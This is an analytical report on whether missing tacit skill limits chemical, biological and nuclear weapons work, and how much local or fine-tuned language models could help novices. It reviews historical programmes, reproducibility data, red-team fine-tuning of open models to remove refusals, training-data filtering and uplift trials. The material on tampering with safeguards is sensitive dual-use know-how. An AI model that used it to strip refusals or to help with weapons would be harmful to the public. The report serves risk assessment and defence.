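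She replies that each new method requires its own skills. In a passage about the synthesis of viruses and genes, which Eden quotes, she writes that skills and laboratory practices "remain essential elements of successful outcomes". A tool may also simplify one step and leave the rest of a long process as hard as before. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, found her account persuasive partly because it helped explain why, if the process is so easy, there has been no large-scale biological attack. Audiences kept asking him this, and he had never been satisfied with his own answer.

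The absence of attacks is weak evidence about skill, though, because few groups may have wanted to carry one out. De-skilling also does happen. Dennis describes how PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers gradually built much of that skill into machines, and today a laboratory worker needs only training on the machine. Similarly, laboratories in the 1930s often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without hiring someone from the group that had invented it, but companies now sell advanced accelerators to industry.

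The amount of tacit knowledge in a task depends on the setting, including the available equipment and what people in the field already know how to do. Dennis points out that many American physicists of the 1930s had built radios as a hobby, so nobody on the bomb project had to teach them soldering and fault-finding. The same written instructions would have been much less useful to people without those skills.

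This counts against treating skill as a permanent barrier, as some readers of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley do. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* calls her book a valuable corrective to the belief that such weapons are trivially easy to make, but says she is too optimistic that the barriers will remain as biotechnology develops. Eden also leaves the matter open, and suggests asking of each new tool what management, equipment and tacit knowledge it requires, what it makes unnecessary, and how often it fails.

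However, the PCR example doesn't fully apply to language models, because a PCR machine does part of the physical work, while a model running on a personal computer only describes it. Cases in which a product replaced skill are better evidence about laboratory automation than about advice.

### Programmes that succeeded, and other reasons for failure

Some countries built nuclear weapons without experts from an earlier programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which seems to count against their argument. They answer that these countries needed years of work and very large staffs to succeed. That is a fair reply about countries, but it means that missing skill delayed their programmes without stopping them.

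Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, explains that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons rarely acquired the skill by hiring foreign weapons scientists. Aspiring nuclear states usually sent their own scientists to train abroad, often in peaceful programmes, and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at a single American national laboratory. There was no exodus of unemployed Soviet weapons experts to hostile states, which Western governments had feared when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Dennis reports that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist. Hands-on training in a related field seems to have given many programmes enough of a foundation to learn the rest.

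Newcomers can also get surprisingly far in designing a weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment" of the 1960s, in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. The experiment is good evidence that explicit knowledge can support a design, but the physicists never had to build the bomb. They were also trained scientists, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

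Poor management is another possible explanation for many of the failures. Eden cites research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, where scientists who feared their dictators gave unrealistic accounts of their progress. Iraq is also one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's main examples of a lack of skill. If fear and bad planning caused much of the delay, a small, well-run group might do better than the history suggests.

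Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can answer that management and skill are compatible explanations, because good managers help people learn from one another and bad ones prevent it. She is probably right, but that makes the two hard to measure separately. The Soviet biological programme is a further complication, because it was badly organised and still produced dangerous agents on an industrial scale, although she describes its success as rather limited.

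There are also very few cases. Only about ten states have built nuclear weapons, and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's count only two have succeeded with biological ones. Researchers know most about programmes that ended, belonged to a state that lost a war, or had members willing to talk. A secret programme that went smoothly might leave little to study. Nearly all the well-documented cases are large state efforts with military requirements, while the claim about local models concerns someone working alone or in a small group. A small group has less to coordinate and might accept a crude result, but it also has fewer skilled people to learn from and less room for failed attempts.

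Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper", meaning that a programme without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The evidence supports him, but it doesn't show how much skill is enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi refused to say how many months or years a weapon takes, because the time depends on urgency, resources and the skills a country already has. The five years at Vector and the ten years for an American bomb designer are how long particular people took to reach a standard their own programme had set, not minimum requirements. We also can't tell from these histories how much a new tool would have shortened the learning, because no country ran the same programme with and without it.

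## How far those findings carry over to chemistry

A chemist could object that findings about nuclear weapons and biology are a poor guide to chemistry. A nuclear weapon combines engineering from many fields, and biological work depends on living things that respond to how people handle them. Ordinary chemistry consists largely of procedures that chemists write down in a standard form and expect others to repeat. If those write-ups are nearly complete, a lack of tacit knowledge matters less, and a model trained on them can help more.

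Part of the argument that skill is a barrier applies only to biology. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the American and Soviet programmes sometimes faced contamination they could not overcome. But her point that written protocols are hard to adapt to a new place might hold for chemistry too. A Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received extensive protocols and samples for a biological weapon designed in Russia, and still took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian facility came to work beside them.

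Chemists can check whether they have the same problem because one of their journals has been sending written procedures from one laboratory to another for a century.

### A journal that repeats every procedure

The journal Organic Syntheses grew out of chemists' frustration with published procedures. When the First World War cut American laboratories off from European suppliers, students at the University of Illinois spent their summers making the chemicals that researchers needed. Published procedures were often so incomplete that an apparently simple synthesis took weeks or months of research, according to a history of the journal by Shriner, Shriner and colleagues. Each student therefore had to write out in detail what they had done, and later students added their own observations. In 1921 the organisers published the first annual volume of these directions. They wanted instructions that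 an advanced student could follow, and an editor's laboratory had to repeat every procedure before it was published.

Organic Syntheses still works this way. Its *Instructions for Authors* require contributors to give much more detail than other journals usually ask for, including photographs of the apparatus, and to have carried out each reaction at least twice themselves. An editorial board member's laboratory must then complete every step successfully at least twice, with results close to those the contributors reported. If the checkers run into trouble, the editor asks the contributors for advice.

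Some procedures fail even with all this help. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) reports that *Organic Syntheses* rejected 7.5% of the articles submitted between 2010 and 2016 because an editor's laboratory could not get reasonably close to the original results. Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) cites an earlier editorial by Danheiser, who was the journal's editor in chief, that put the failure rate at about 12% for 1982 to 2005 and at 3–5% more recently. *A Celebration of the Publication of the 100th Volume of Organic Syntheses* (Faul and Brummond, 2023) gives a rate of about 10% for the whole period since 1982.

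These rates probably understate the problem in chemistry as a whole. The editors approve an outline before inviting a full procedure, then review the procedure before anyone tries it. Depth-First suggests that the procedures they check are therefore among the best the field can offer. Contributors also know that someone will repeat their work, which must discourage them from overstating their results. Checked reactions are a tiny share of the literature. By Faul and Brummond's figures, Organic Syntheses covers about 7,000 reactions, while the commercial database SciFinder holds about 150 million.

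However, a procedure that fails a check has usually still worked in part. The journal rejects a procedure if the checkers get much less of the product than the authors did, or too much of something else. Bergman and Danheiser say that chemists rarely fail completely to repeat a published result but often have trouble matching the reported numbers. This also helps explain why 87% of chemists in a 2016 Nature survey had tried and failed to reproduce another laboratory's experiment. The survey counted chemists rather than experiments, and someone who repeats published work for years is likely to have at least one procedure fail.

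### What the write-ups leave out

Few of the failures are due to fraud. Bergman and Danheiser think most problems involve genuine results that are hard to reproduce in another laboratory. According to an article in Chemistry World, the most common cause is too little detail in the published method, and Scientific American refers to "unwritten tweaks" missing from chemistry's standard format.

Sometimes a paper leaves out a detail because its authors didn't know it. Faul and Brummond describe a reaction that stopped working when a laboratory used a purer version of one ingredient. The reaction had depended on traces of an impurity, just as the laser had depended on a short wire before anyone knew that the wire mattered. Once chemists understood this, they added the right substance deliberately and wrote it into the procedure.

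Both kinds of omission are what Collins calls relational knowledge, since people can put them into words once they notice them. At Organic Syntheses, noticing them is routine. Its editors say that a procedure frequently needs some modification before it works reliably, and the published article contains the modified version. This is good evidence for Brent and McKelvey's view, because it shows that chemists can write down much of what ordinary papers omit, well enough for strangers to succeed more than nine times in ten.

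But a second laboratory had to repeat the work to find out what was missing. A language model could save the checkers time by suggesting likely causes of a failure, as the original authors do when an editor contacts them, but it could not replace the second run.

The people who check the procedures are also far from novices. They work in the laboratories of distinguished chemists, and Organic Syntheses prints a notice that its procedures are only for people with "proper training in experimental organic chemistry". The text leaves out everything such a reader already knows, which is why it can be so complete about the rest. One contributor to the journal's centenary symposium gave the example of a common reagent that is convenient to use when planning a reaction on paper but takes specialised technique to prepare safely. She teaches her students that technique in a laboratory course.

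Bergman and Danheiser recommend that research groups test their own instructions on a colleague who has no experience in the area. This is a sensible check on the writing, but the colleague is still a chemist. The failure rate of 1 in 13 measures how often very good text leaves out something a trained reader needs. It can't be used to estimate how a beginner would do with the same text, or how anyone would do with instructions for a weapon, which no journal has checked in this way.

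### Aum Shinrikyo

The evidence on illicit chemistry comes from the few groups that have tried it. The best-known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect that released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and again on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to *Study*, a Fox News report on research into the sect's weapons programmes.

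*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) presents that research, the result of a project lasting several years. Unlike a beginner with a laptop, the sect had ample money, committed members and ministries like a government's. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist behind its nerve agents, had studied at the University of Tsukuba. Even so, its efforts were often bumbling, and the researchers considered persistence the key to its eventual success. They stressed that terrorists need time, because they learn by trial and error and every trial carries risks.

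CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the project, as saying at its launch that with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." Appropriate training is a large condition, so the remark supports the view of chemistry as a matter of recipes less than it seems to. Organic Syntheses sets much the same condition for its readers, and Aum met it by having trained people among its members.

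Aum also tried to make biological weapons, but failed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, finds this failure significant because the sect had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) attributes the failure primarily to a lack of tacit knowledge, and says the sect's lead biologist lacked the expertise the work required.

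The same sect ran both programmes, with the same leader and the same need for secrecy, but different people worked on each. Comparing them therefore can't separate the demands of the subject from the abilities of the staff. A better biologist or a worse chemist might have changed the results. The history does support the narrower conclusion that the sect's ample money and determination did not make up for missing expertise.

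### Islamic State

Unlike Aum, Islamic State held territory. While it controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul, it could work on weapons without hiding from the local police. It recruited a specialised team for its chemical programme and carried out at least 76 chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq between 2014 and 2017, according to the European Leadership Network. The attacks caused few casualties for their number.

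The same commentary attributes the programme's limits mainly to the fact that few of the group's members had advanced technical knowledge. That fits the histories of the state programmes, but Islamic State was also fighting a war on several fronts, and military pressure could have held it back whatever its members knew. The case also shows that a group with limited expertise can fall well short of the standard of success for a state programme and still attack people dozens of times.

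Islamic State also tried to pass on its knowledge remotely, sending instructions online to operatives in Australia in a plot that came to light in 2017. The case doesn't show whether the operatives could have turned those instructions into a weapon.

### The Norwegian attacker

Brent and McKelvey's Norwegian case is the strongest evidence against the importance of training, because the man had neither a team nor a degree in science. On 22 July 2011 he bombed the government headquarters in Oslo with an explosive he had made himself, and then shot people at a youth camp. The Norwegian Police's *Summary of Evaluation Report on the Events of 22 July 2011* puts the death toll at 77, mostly from the shooting. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes him as having no formal scientific training and relying heavily on what he found online.

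Brent and McKelvey are right that a person without formal training can sometimes carry out demanding and dangerous chemistry, and a single case is enough to show it. Safety assessments that treat the lack of a degree as a guarantee that someone can't do such work should change.

Estimating a probability from one success is much harder. It would require knowing how many people with similar backgrounds made a serious attempt, and nobody has a reliable count. Those who gave up early may never have been noticed, while a man who succeeded and then committed mass murder became one of the most closely studied criminals in Europe. His case is consistent with a success rate of one in five or one in five hundred, and those rates call for different policies.

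Much of what is known about how he learned comes from his own account, which he wrote for people he hoped would follow him, and he had reasons to make himself look capable. Any detailed explanation of why he succeeded therefore depends on his honesty, even though the fact that he succeeded does not.

The explanation matters because Brent and McKelvey use the case to question the whole idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he needed more than written instructions, and persistence and repeated problem-solving took the place of formal expertise. If so, he did acquire practical skill, but he acquired it alone, like Polanyi's driver with the manual. The case is then strong evidence that some people can learn such skills without a teacher, but it is no evidence that they can skip the practice.

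How far the case applies beyond explosives is also uncertain. Brent and McKelvey extend it to biology by comparing the complexity of his work with that of work on viruses. Complexity is a reasonable basis for comparison, but two tasks that look equally complex on paper may differ in how easily a worker can tell that something has gone wrong, and self-teaching depends heavily on that.

He succeeded more than a decade before anyone could ask a chatbot for help, which complicates using his case as a warning about AI. If open sources were enough for him, a model might have saved him time without changing the outcome. Uplift depends on how many people would fail or give up with the same sources but succeed with a model, and his case can't show that number.

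Studying many cases together makes conclusions less dependent on one memorable attacker. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) wrote *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* for a series comparing complex engineering by violent non-state groups. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines case studies with comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. Such methods still depend on judgement when there are few cases.

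### Which findings transfer

Written instructions depend on skills the reader already has, and this is the finding that carries over best. It holds for Soviet factory staff and for readers of Organic Syntheses, even though the journal tries harder than almost any other to leave nothing out. In both settings, people also have to adapt a procedure to a new place, and it helps if they can ask those who first did the work. The lessons about secrecy and management probably carry over too.

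MacKenzie and Spinardi's bomb designers and the virologists at Vector needed years to learn their work, but a competent chemist would not necessarily face delays of the same length, because trained chemists can repeat most carefully written procedures in their own field. The delays could still be long. The journal's checks cover legitimate chemistry done openly in well-equipped laboratories, and they end with a pure sample in a flask, after which a weapons programme has further work to do.

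The largest uncertainty is the size of the gap between a beginner and the trained reader chemists write for. Neither Organic Syntheses nor a model's good scores on written chemistry questions measure this gap. Aum had chemists, so its case doesn't show what beginners can do, and the Norwegian attacker is only one person.

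## What fine-tuning adds to a local model and what it leaves out

A beginner who can't follow writing meant for chemists might hope that a model fine-tuned on enough chemistry would supply the missing knowledge. Whether it can depends on what fine-tuning does to a model.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the most common kind of fine-tuning, a program runs the model over the chosen examples and scores its predictions with a quantity called the loss:

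$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the example, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when this probability is close to 1, and more as the probability falls. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats this many times, so the model gets steadily better at producing text like its examples.

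Suppose someone tunes a model on school-laboratory procedures for growing crystals, many of which contain the phrase "until the crystals look dry". Before tuning, the model might give "dry" a probability of 0.2, because "clear" and "clean" would also fit. The word adds about 1.6 to the loss. If tuning raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds about 0.1.

The model has now learned the descriptions of crystals in school procedures, but its training included no observations of real crystals. The training loss would fall just as far if every procedure were wrong. A pupil who asks when to stop will get the right phrase but will still have to look in the dish and decide, without a teacher there to look too.

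More text can help a little. A better handbook might explain that damp crystals clump together and dry ones slide apart, and a model fine-tuned on it could pass that on. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. The pupil still has to learn to see the difference, which is a somatic skill.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a scorer rates them and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The model may find better answers this way than any it has been shown. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Properly checking a laboratory procedure requires someone to do the experiment. Otherwise, the scorer must rely on written material such as an answer key.

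### Recall, style, willingness and ability

When a fine-tuned model seems to have learned chemistry, it often just recalls more readily what it had already learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. Any set of examples that one user could collect is tiny compared with the pre-training data. In a 2023 study of small models, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capabilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them.

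Fine-tuning changes a model's style quickly. The crystal model would soon write like a school worksheet, with numbered steps and a reminder to wear goggles. That style is useful to a teacher, but it also makes a wrong answer look like a good procedure to a beginner, who has little else to judge it by.

Tuning can also make a model answer questions it used to refuse. Its test score may then rise a lot even though the tuning added no knowledge. Anyone who reports that tuning made a model more dangerous has to say how much of the change came from fewer refusals.

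Fine-tuning does sometimes add ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, describes experiments in which people discussed political issues with AI models and researchers measured how far their attitudes moved. Small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones. This training increased persuasiveness more than making the model bigger did.

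This result is the best argument for expecting a lot from a small specialised model, but persuasion, like the tutoring in Cho and colleagues' experiment, is done entirely in words, and researchers can measure its success by asking people a question. The training also made the models' claims noticeably less accurate. A model can still persuade people with inaccurate claims, but someone following its instructions in a laboratory needs them to be correct.

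### When the examples contain unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts, which is presumably what a user who tunes one on a narrow field wants. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first worked out which of a large set of simple factual questions a model could already answer, then tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts.

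The models learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As they learned the unfamiliar facts, they made more mistakes about things they had previously got right, in proportion to the number of new facts learned. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning them to give confident answers with no basis in their earlier training also taught them a habit of answering confidently even when they don't know the answer.

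The experiment used short questions and a model that is now old, so the size of the effect may be different today. It is still evidence against the idea that a user can turn a model into a specialist by fine-tuning it on a library of specialist texts. A novice would also have trouble noticing the damage, because the errors can affect ordinary facts that nobody thought to test again.

Giving a model a document along with the question is easier than fine-tuning the model on it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with almost no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Fine-tuning may therefore add little beyond convenience for facts that a user already has on file.

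### What chemists don't write down

Published chemistry mostly records what worked. A chemist who succeeds on the twelfth attempt writes up that one and leaves the other eleven in a notebook. Journals have little reason to print failures, and chemists get no credit for them. Publishing a failure can also embarrass the chemist or help a competitor, as the British laser builders knew.

Published procedures give a model a lopsided set of examples, because each instruction is usually followed by the next one, even though a beginner who carries out a step may be most likely to find that something looks wrong. A model trained to predict this text will tend to carry on as though the step had succeeded unless the user reports that it didn't.

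The literature covers some failures. Textbooks have troubleshooting sections, students complain in online forums, and *Organic Syntheses* prints notes about difficulties its checkers ran into. General models were trained on much of this material, which helps explain why they do well on written troubleshooting questions. But these sources record only the failures that somebody noticed, understood and thought worth mentioning.

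Bench judgement is harder to find in text because people may not know they are exercising it. The technician in Transfyr's laboratory who started her timer late would have written "90 seconds" in her protocol in good faith. A model tuned on a thousand protocols like hers would learn the 90 seconds but not the unrecorded delay.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most of this suggests that fine-tuning should add modestly to what a model can do in a specialised science. OpenAI tested that in August 2025, while preparing to release an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That measure is of limited use when anyone can alter the model afterwards, so OpenAI altered gpt-oss itself before releasing it.

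*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's staff tried to make the model as capable as possible of assisting harm in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to know how capable a determined attacker could make the model, and whether the result would be more dangerous than what was already available.

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and they used OpenAI's best training methods. They noted that assembling some of the training material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Their result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what an amateur would manage.

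The comparison models were three leading open models from Chinese developers and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 in cybersecurity. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, but often by a small margin. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the untuned gpt-oss. OpenAI took these results as evidence that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risks, and it released the model.

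The scores on individual tests are more informative than the overall verdict. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above human experts. Much of that jump must come from willingness to answer, since a model can't gain expertise just by ceasing to refuse. Wallace and colleagues attribute the general improvement partly to compliance and partly to greater capability.

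The tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI's well-funded team had excellent tools, noticed this weakness early and added training material aimed directly at it. The task itself is only a written version of laboratory judgement.

The model scored slightly higher than o3 on only one test, which measured what OpenAI calls tacit knowledge. But marking a test requires correct answers, so someone must already have put that knowledge into words. A good score therefore shows that the model has picked up a lot of what Collins calls relational knowledge, which gives Brent and McKelvey limited support.

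OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release gpt-oss. But it tuned only gpt-oss and left the other open models as they were, which worked against that interest by making gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than if it had tuned them all.

The larger problem for dangerous chemistry is that the published tests covered biology rather than chemistry, although OpenAI's framework puts both risks in the same category. Nobody tried the model's advice in a lab, either. A January 2026 preprint reported that fine-tuning an open model raised its scores on written hazardous-chemistry tasks, closing part of the gap with a stronger model.

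### What other developers have reported

In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. They had examined the documentation for the ten most popular families of open language models released between January and October 2025, limited to one per developer. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when somebody tampered with the model.

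Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may run such a test without reporting it. Their survey also stopped at October 2025, so it doesn't cover later releases.

At least one company, the American firm Thinking Machines, has done something similar. It released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The company says the altered models gave no new uplift on these tasks and remained comparable to other open models.

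This test included chemistry, so in that respect it is more relevant than OpenAI's. But Thinking Machines gives no scores, and it describes tuning the models for compliance rather than expertise. The test therefore shows what the models would do without their refusals, but not how much a specialist could add. The company also says its models are not the most capable at the frontier, so Casper and colleagues' statement about frontier releases may still hold.

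If developers compare each new model with existing open ones, every release can add a little risk and still pass while the total risk keeps rising. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers periodically check for this. It also calls worst-case tests under adversarial tuning a necessary step before an open release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose GLM-4.5 model was among those with no reported tampering test in the 2025 survey.

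### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In OpenAI's August 2025 comparison, o3 was the upper reference point, but an open model had probably passed it within nine months. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, on which gpt-oss scores about 141 and o3 about 147. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152 without special tuning by outsiders. The margins of error overlap, and the index is not a test of biology or chemistry.

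*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap between open and closed models. For each leading open model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

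Other estimates depend on what the researchers measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months for general capability, but longer gaps for cybersecurity and for a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute's range of four to eight months combines a general index with a measure of the length of software tasks a model can complete.

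| Estimate | What it measures | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best open model | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Raschka | General index, best American open model | December 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
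| UK AI Security Institute | General index and long software tasks | Models to October 2025 | 4–8 months |

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the estimates differ partly because developers who trail the leaders may concentrate on the best-known benchmarks. If so, the shortest estimates somewhat understate how far open models lag. The gap in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for recent models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. None of these estimates measures ability in chemistry.

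They also compare open models with publicly available closed models. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Anyone can download the largest open models, but Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced groups. Someone with an ordinary computer has to use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A model on an ordinary computer might therefore be up to a year behind the frontier, instead of three months.

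That delay protects people only for a while, and the cost of tuning may protect them even less, because one skilled team can alter a model and post it for people without that skill to download. Tse and colleagues treat this as a reason to set lower limits on dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones.

For hands-on skill, a short lag between closed and local models implies only that a local model will, within months, be able to give a novice the same guidance on laboratory work that closed models can, with nobody watching. Catching up won't supply any part of the skill that closed models can't convey.

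### Removing hazardous text before training

A developer who can't recall a released model might at least filter hazardous documents out of its pre-training text. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in it, where a little further training can expose it again, but a filtered model should have much less to expose.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study in which O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from models' training data. The models did much worse on tests of that knowledge and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, while earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

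Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available. The UK AI Security Institute is more reserved, calling the evidence early and the technique's precision in practice unclear. Filtering is also durable only relative to other defences. Casper and colleagues, one of whom led the *Deep Ignorance* study, warn that even thousands of steps of tuning might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The tuning would also require suitable text, and they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

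OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, after removing the refusals from both. gpt-oss did no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, which suggests that the halving didn't work.

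The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model that reads half as many accounts of a fact can still learn it, whereas a model that reads none has to work it out. Wallace and colleagues also draw a more reassuring inference from the same result. If removing half of the biology data did little harm to the model's performance, putting more back might not help an attacker much.

Most of the successful filtering experiments concern biology, and chemistry may be harder to filter. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. Casper and colleagues interpret the research as showing that filtering works better for whole scientific domains than for niche topics within them. Dangerous chemistry is a niche topic inside a very large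 and useful science, and nobody would want a general model that had never read any chemistry. A model could probably reconstruct more of what a filter removed in chemistry than in biology, but the published evidence doesn't settle it.

A filter also can't stop a user from supplying the missing document with the question. One of the models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer from a supplied textbook.

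These experiments bear on tacit knowledge, though they weren't designed to study it. They train a model on plenty of general biology but leave out certain documents, and the model then lacks much of what those documents contained because it doesn't simply deduce it from the rest. Know-how that nobody ever wrote down is similarly missing from every model's training text, which is a reason to expect models to lack a good deal of it too.

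However, the filtered models were fairly small, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that a capable model may be able to work out what a filter removed through general reasoning alone. Such a model might also work out some of what chemists leave unsaid, so better reasoning would weaken both protections.

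## What uplift studies have found on paper and in the laboratory

Uplift studies test how people perform with a model's help, which the model's own test scores don't measure, before or after fine-tuning. In most of these studies, people produce something written, such as a plan, a laboratory protocol or answers to questions. In a few, they do the laboratory work themselves.

### Plans and protocols

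Early studies found little benefit from language models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, summarises two from 2024. RAND found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans written with a language model and those written without one. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 made their answers slightly more accurate at most, and chance could explain the difference. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested were much weaker than today's.

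Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes later trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

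Anthropic's written account doesn't give the scores or the number of participants, so it is hard to judge the size of the gain. A fall in errors also doesn't necessarily mean that any of the plans would have worked, because one fatal error is enough to make a plan fail. Still, Anthropic took its test results seriously enough to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections.

Writing a protocol is a narrower task than planning a whole project, and easier to mark. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. It marked a protocol as infeasible if an essential component was missing, and checked its marking by trying selected AI-generated protocols in a laboratory. People who used leading models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

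That is a big effect, but it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If $p_1$ is the success rate with a model and $p_0$ the rate without one, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The institute gives an odds ratio of 4.7 without the success rates behind it. The ratio could mean a rise from 10% to 34%, in which case most novices with a model still fail, or from 50% to 82%, in which case most succeed.

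In a small trial from November 2026, the AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3 to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models people could already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known virus, using only the one model they had been given. Markers looked for 14 things that a workable protocol should contain. Fewer of Beam's users than Kimi K3's scored any points, and their best score was lower. The trial shows which model helped more, but not whether either was better than the internet, because every participant had a model.

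### Novices who outscored experts

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, give a much fuller account of uplift on written and computer-based work. They recruited 57 biology novices. Ten, from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with models or without. People with models could consult several leading ones from mid-2025 and compare their answers. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

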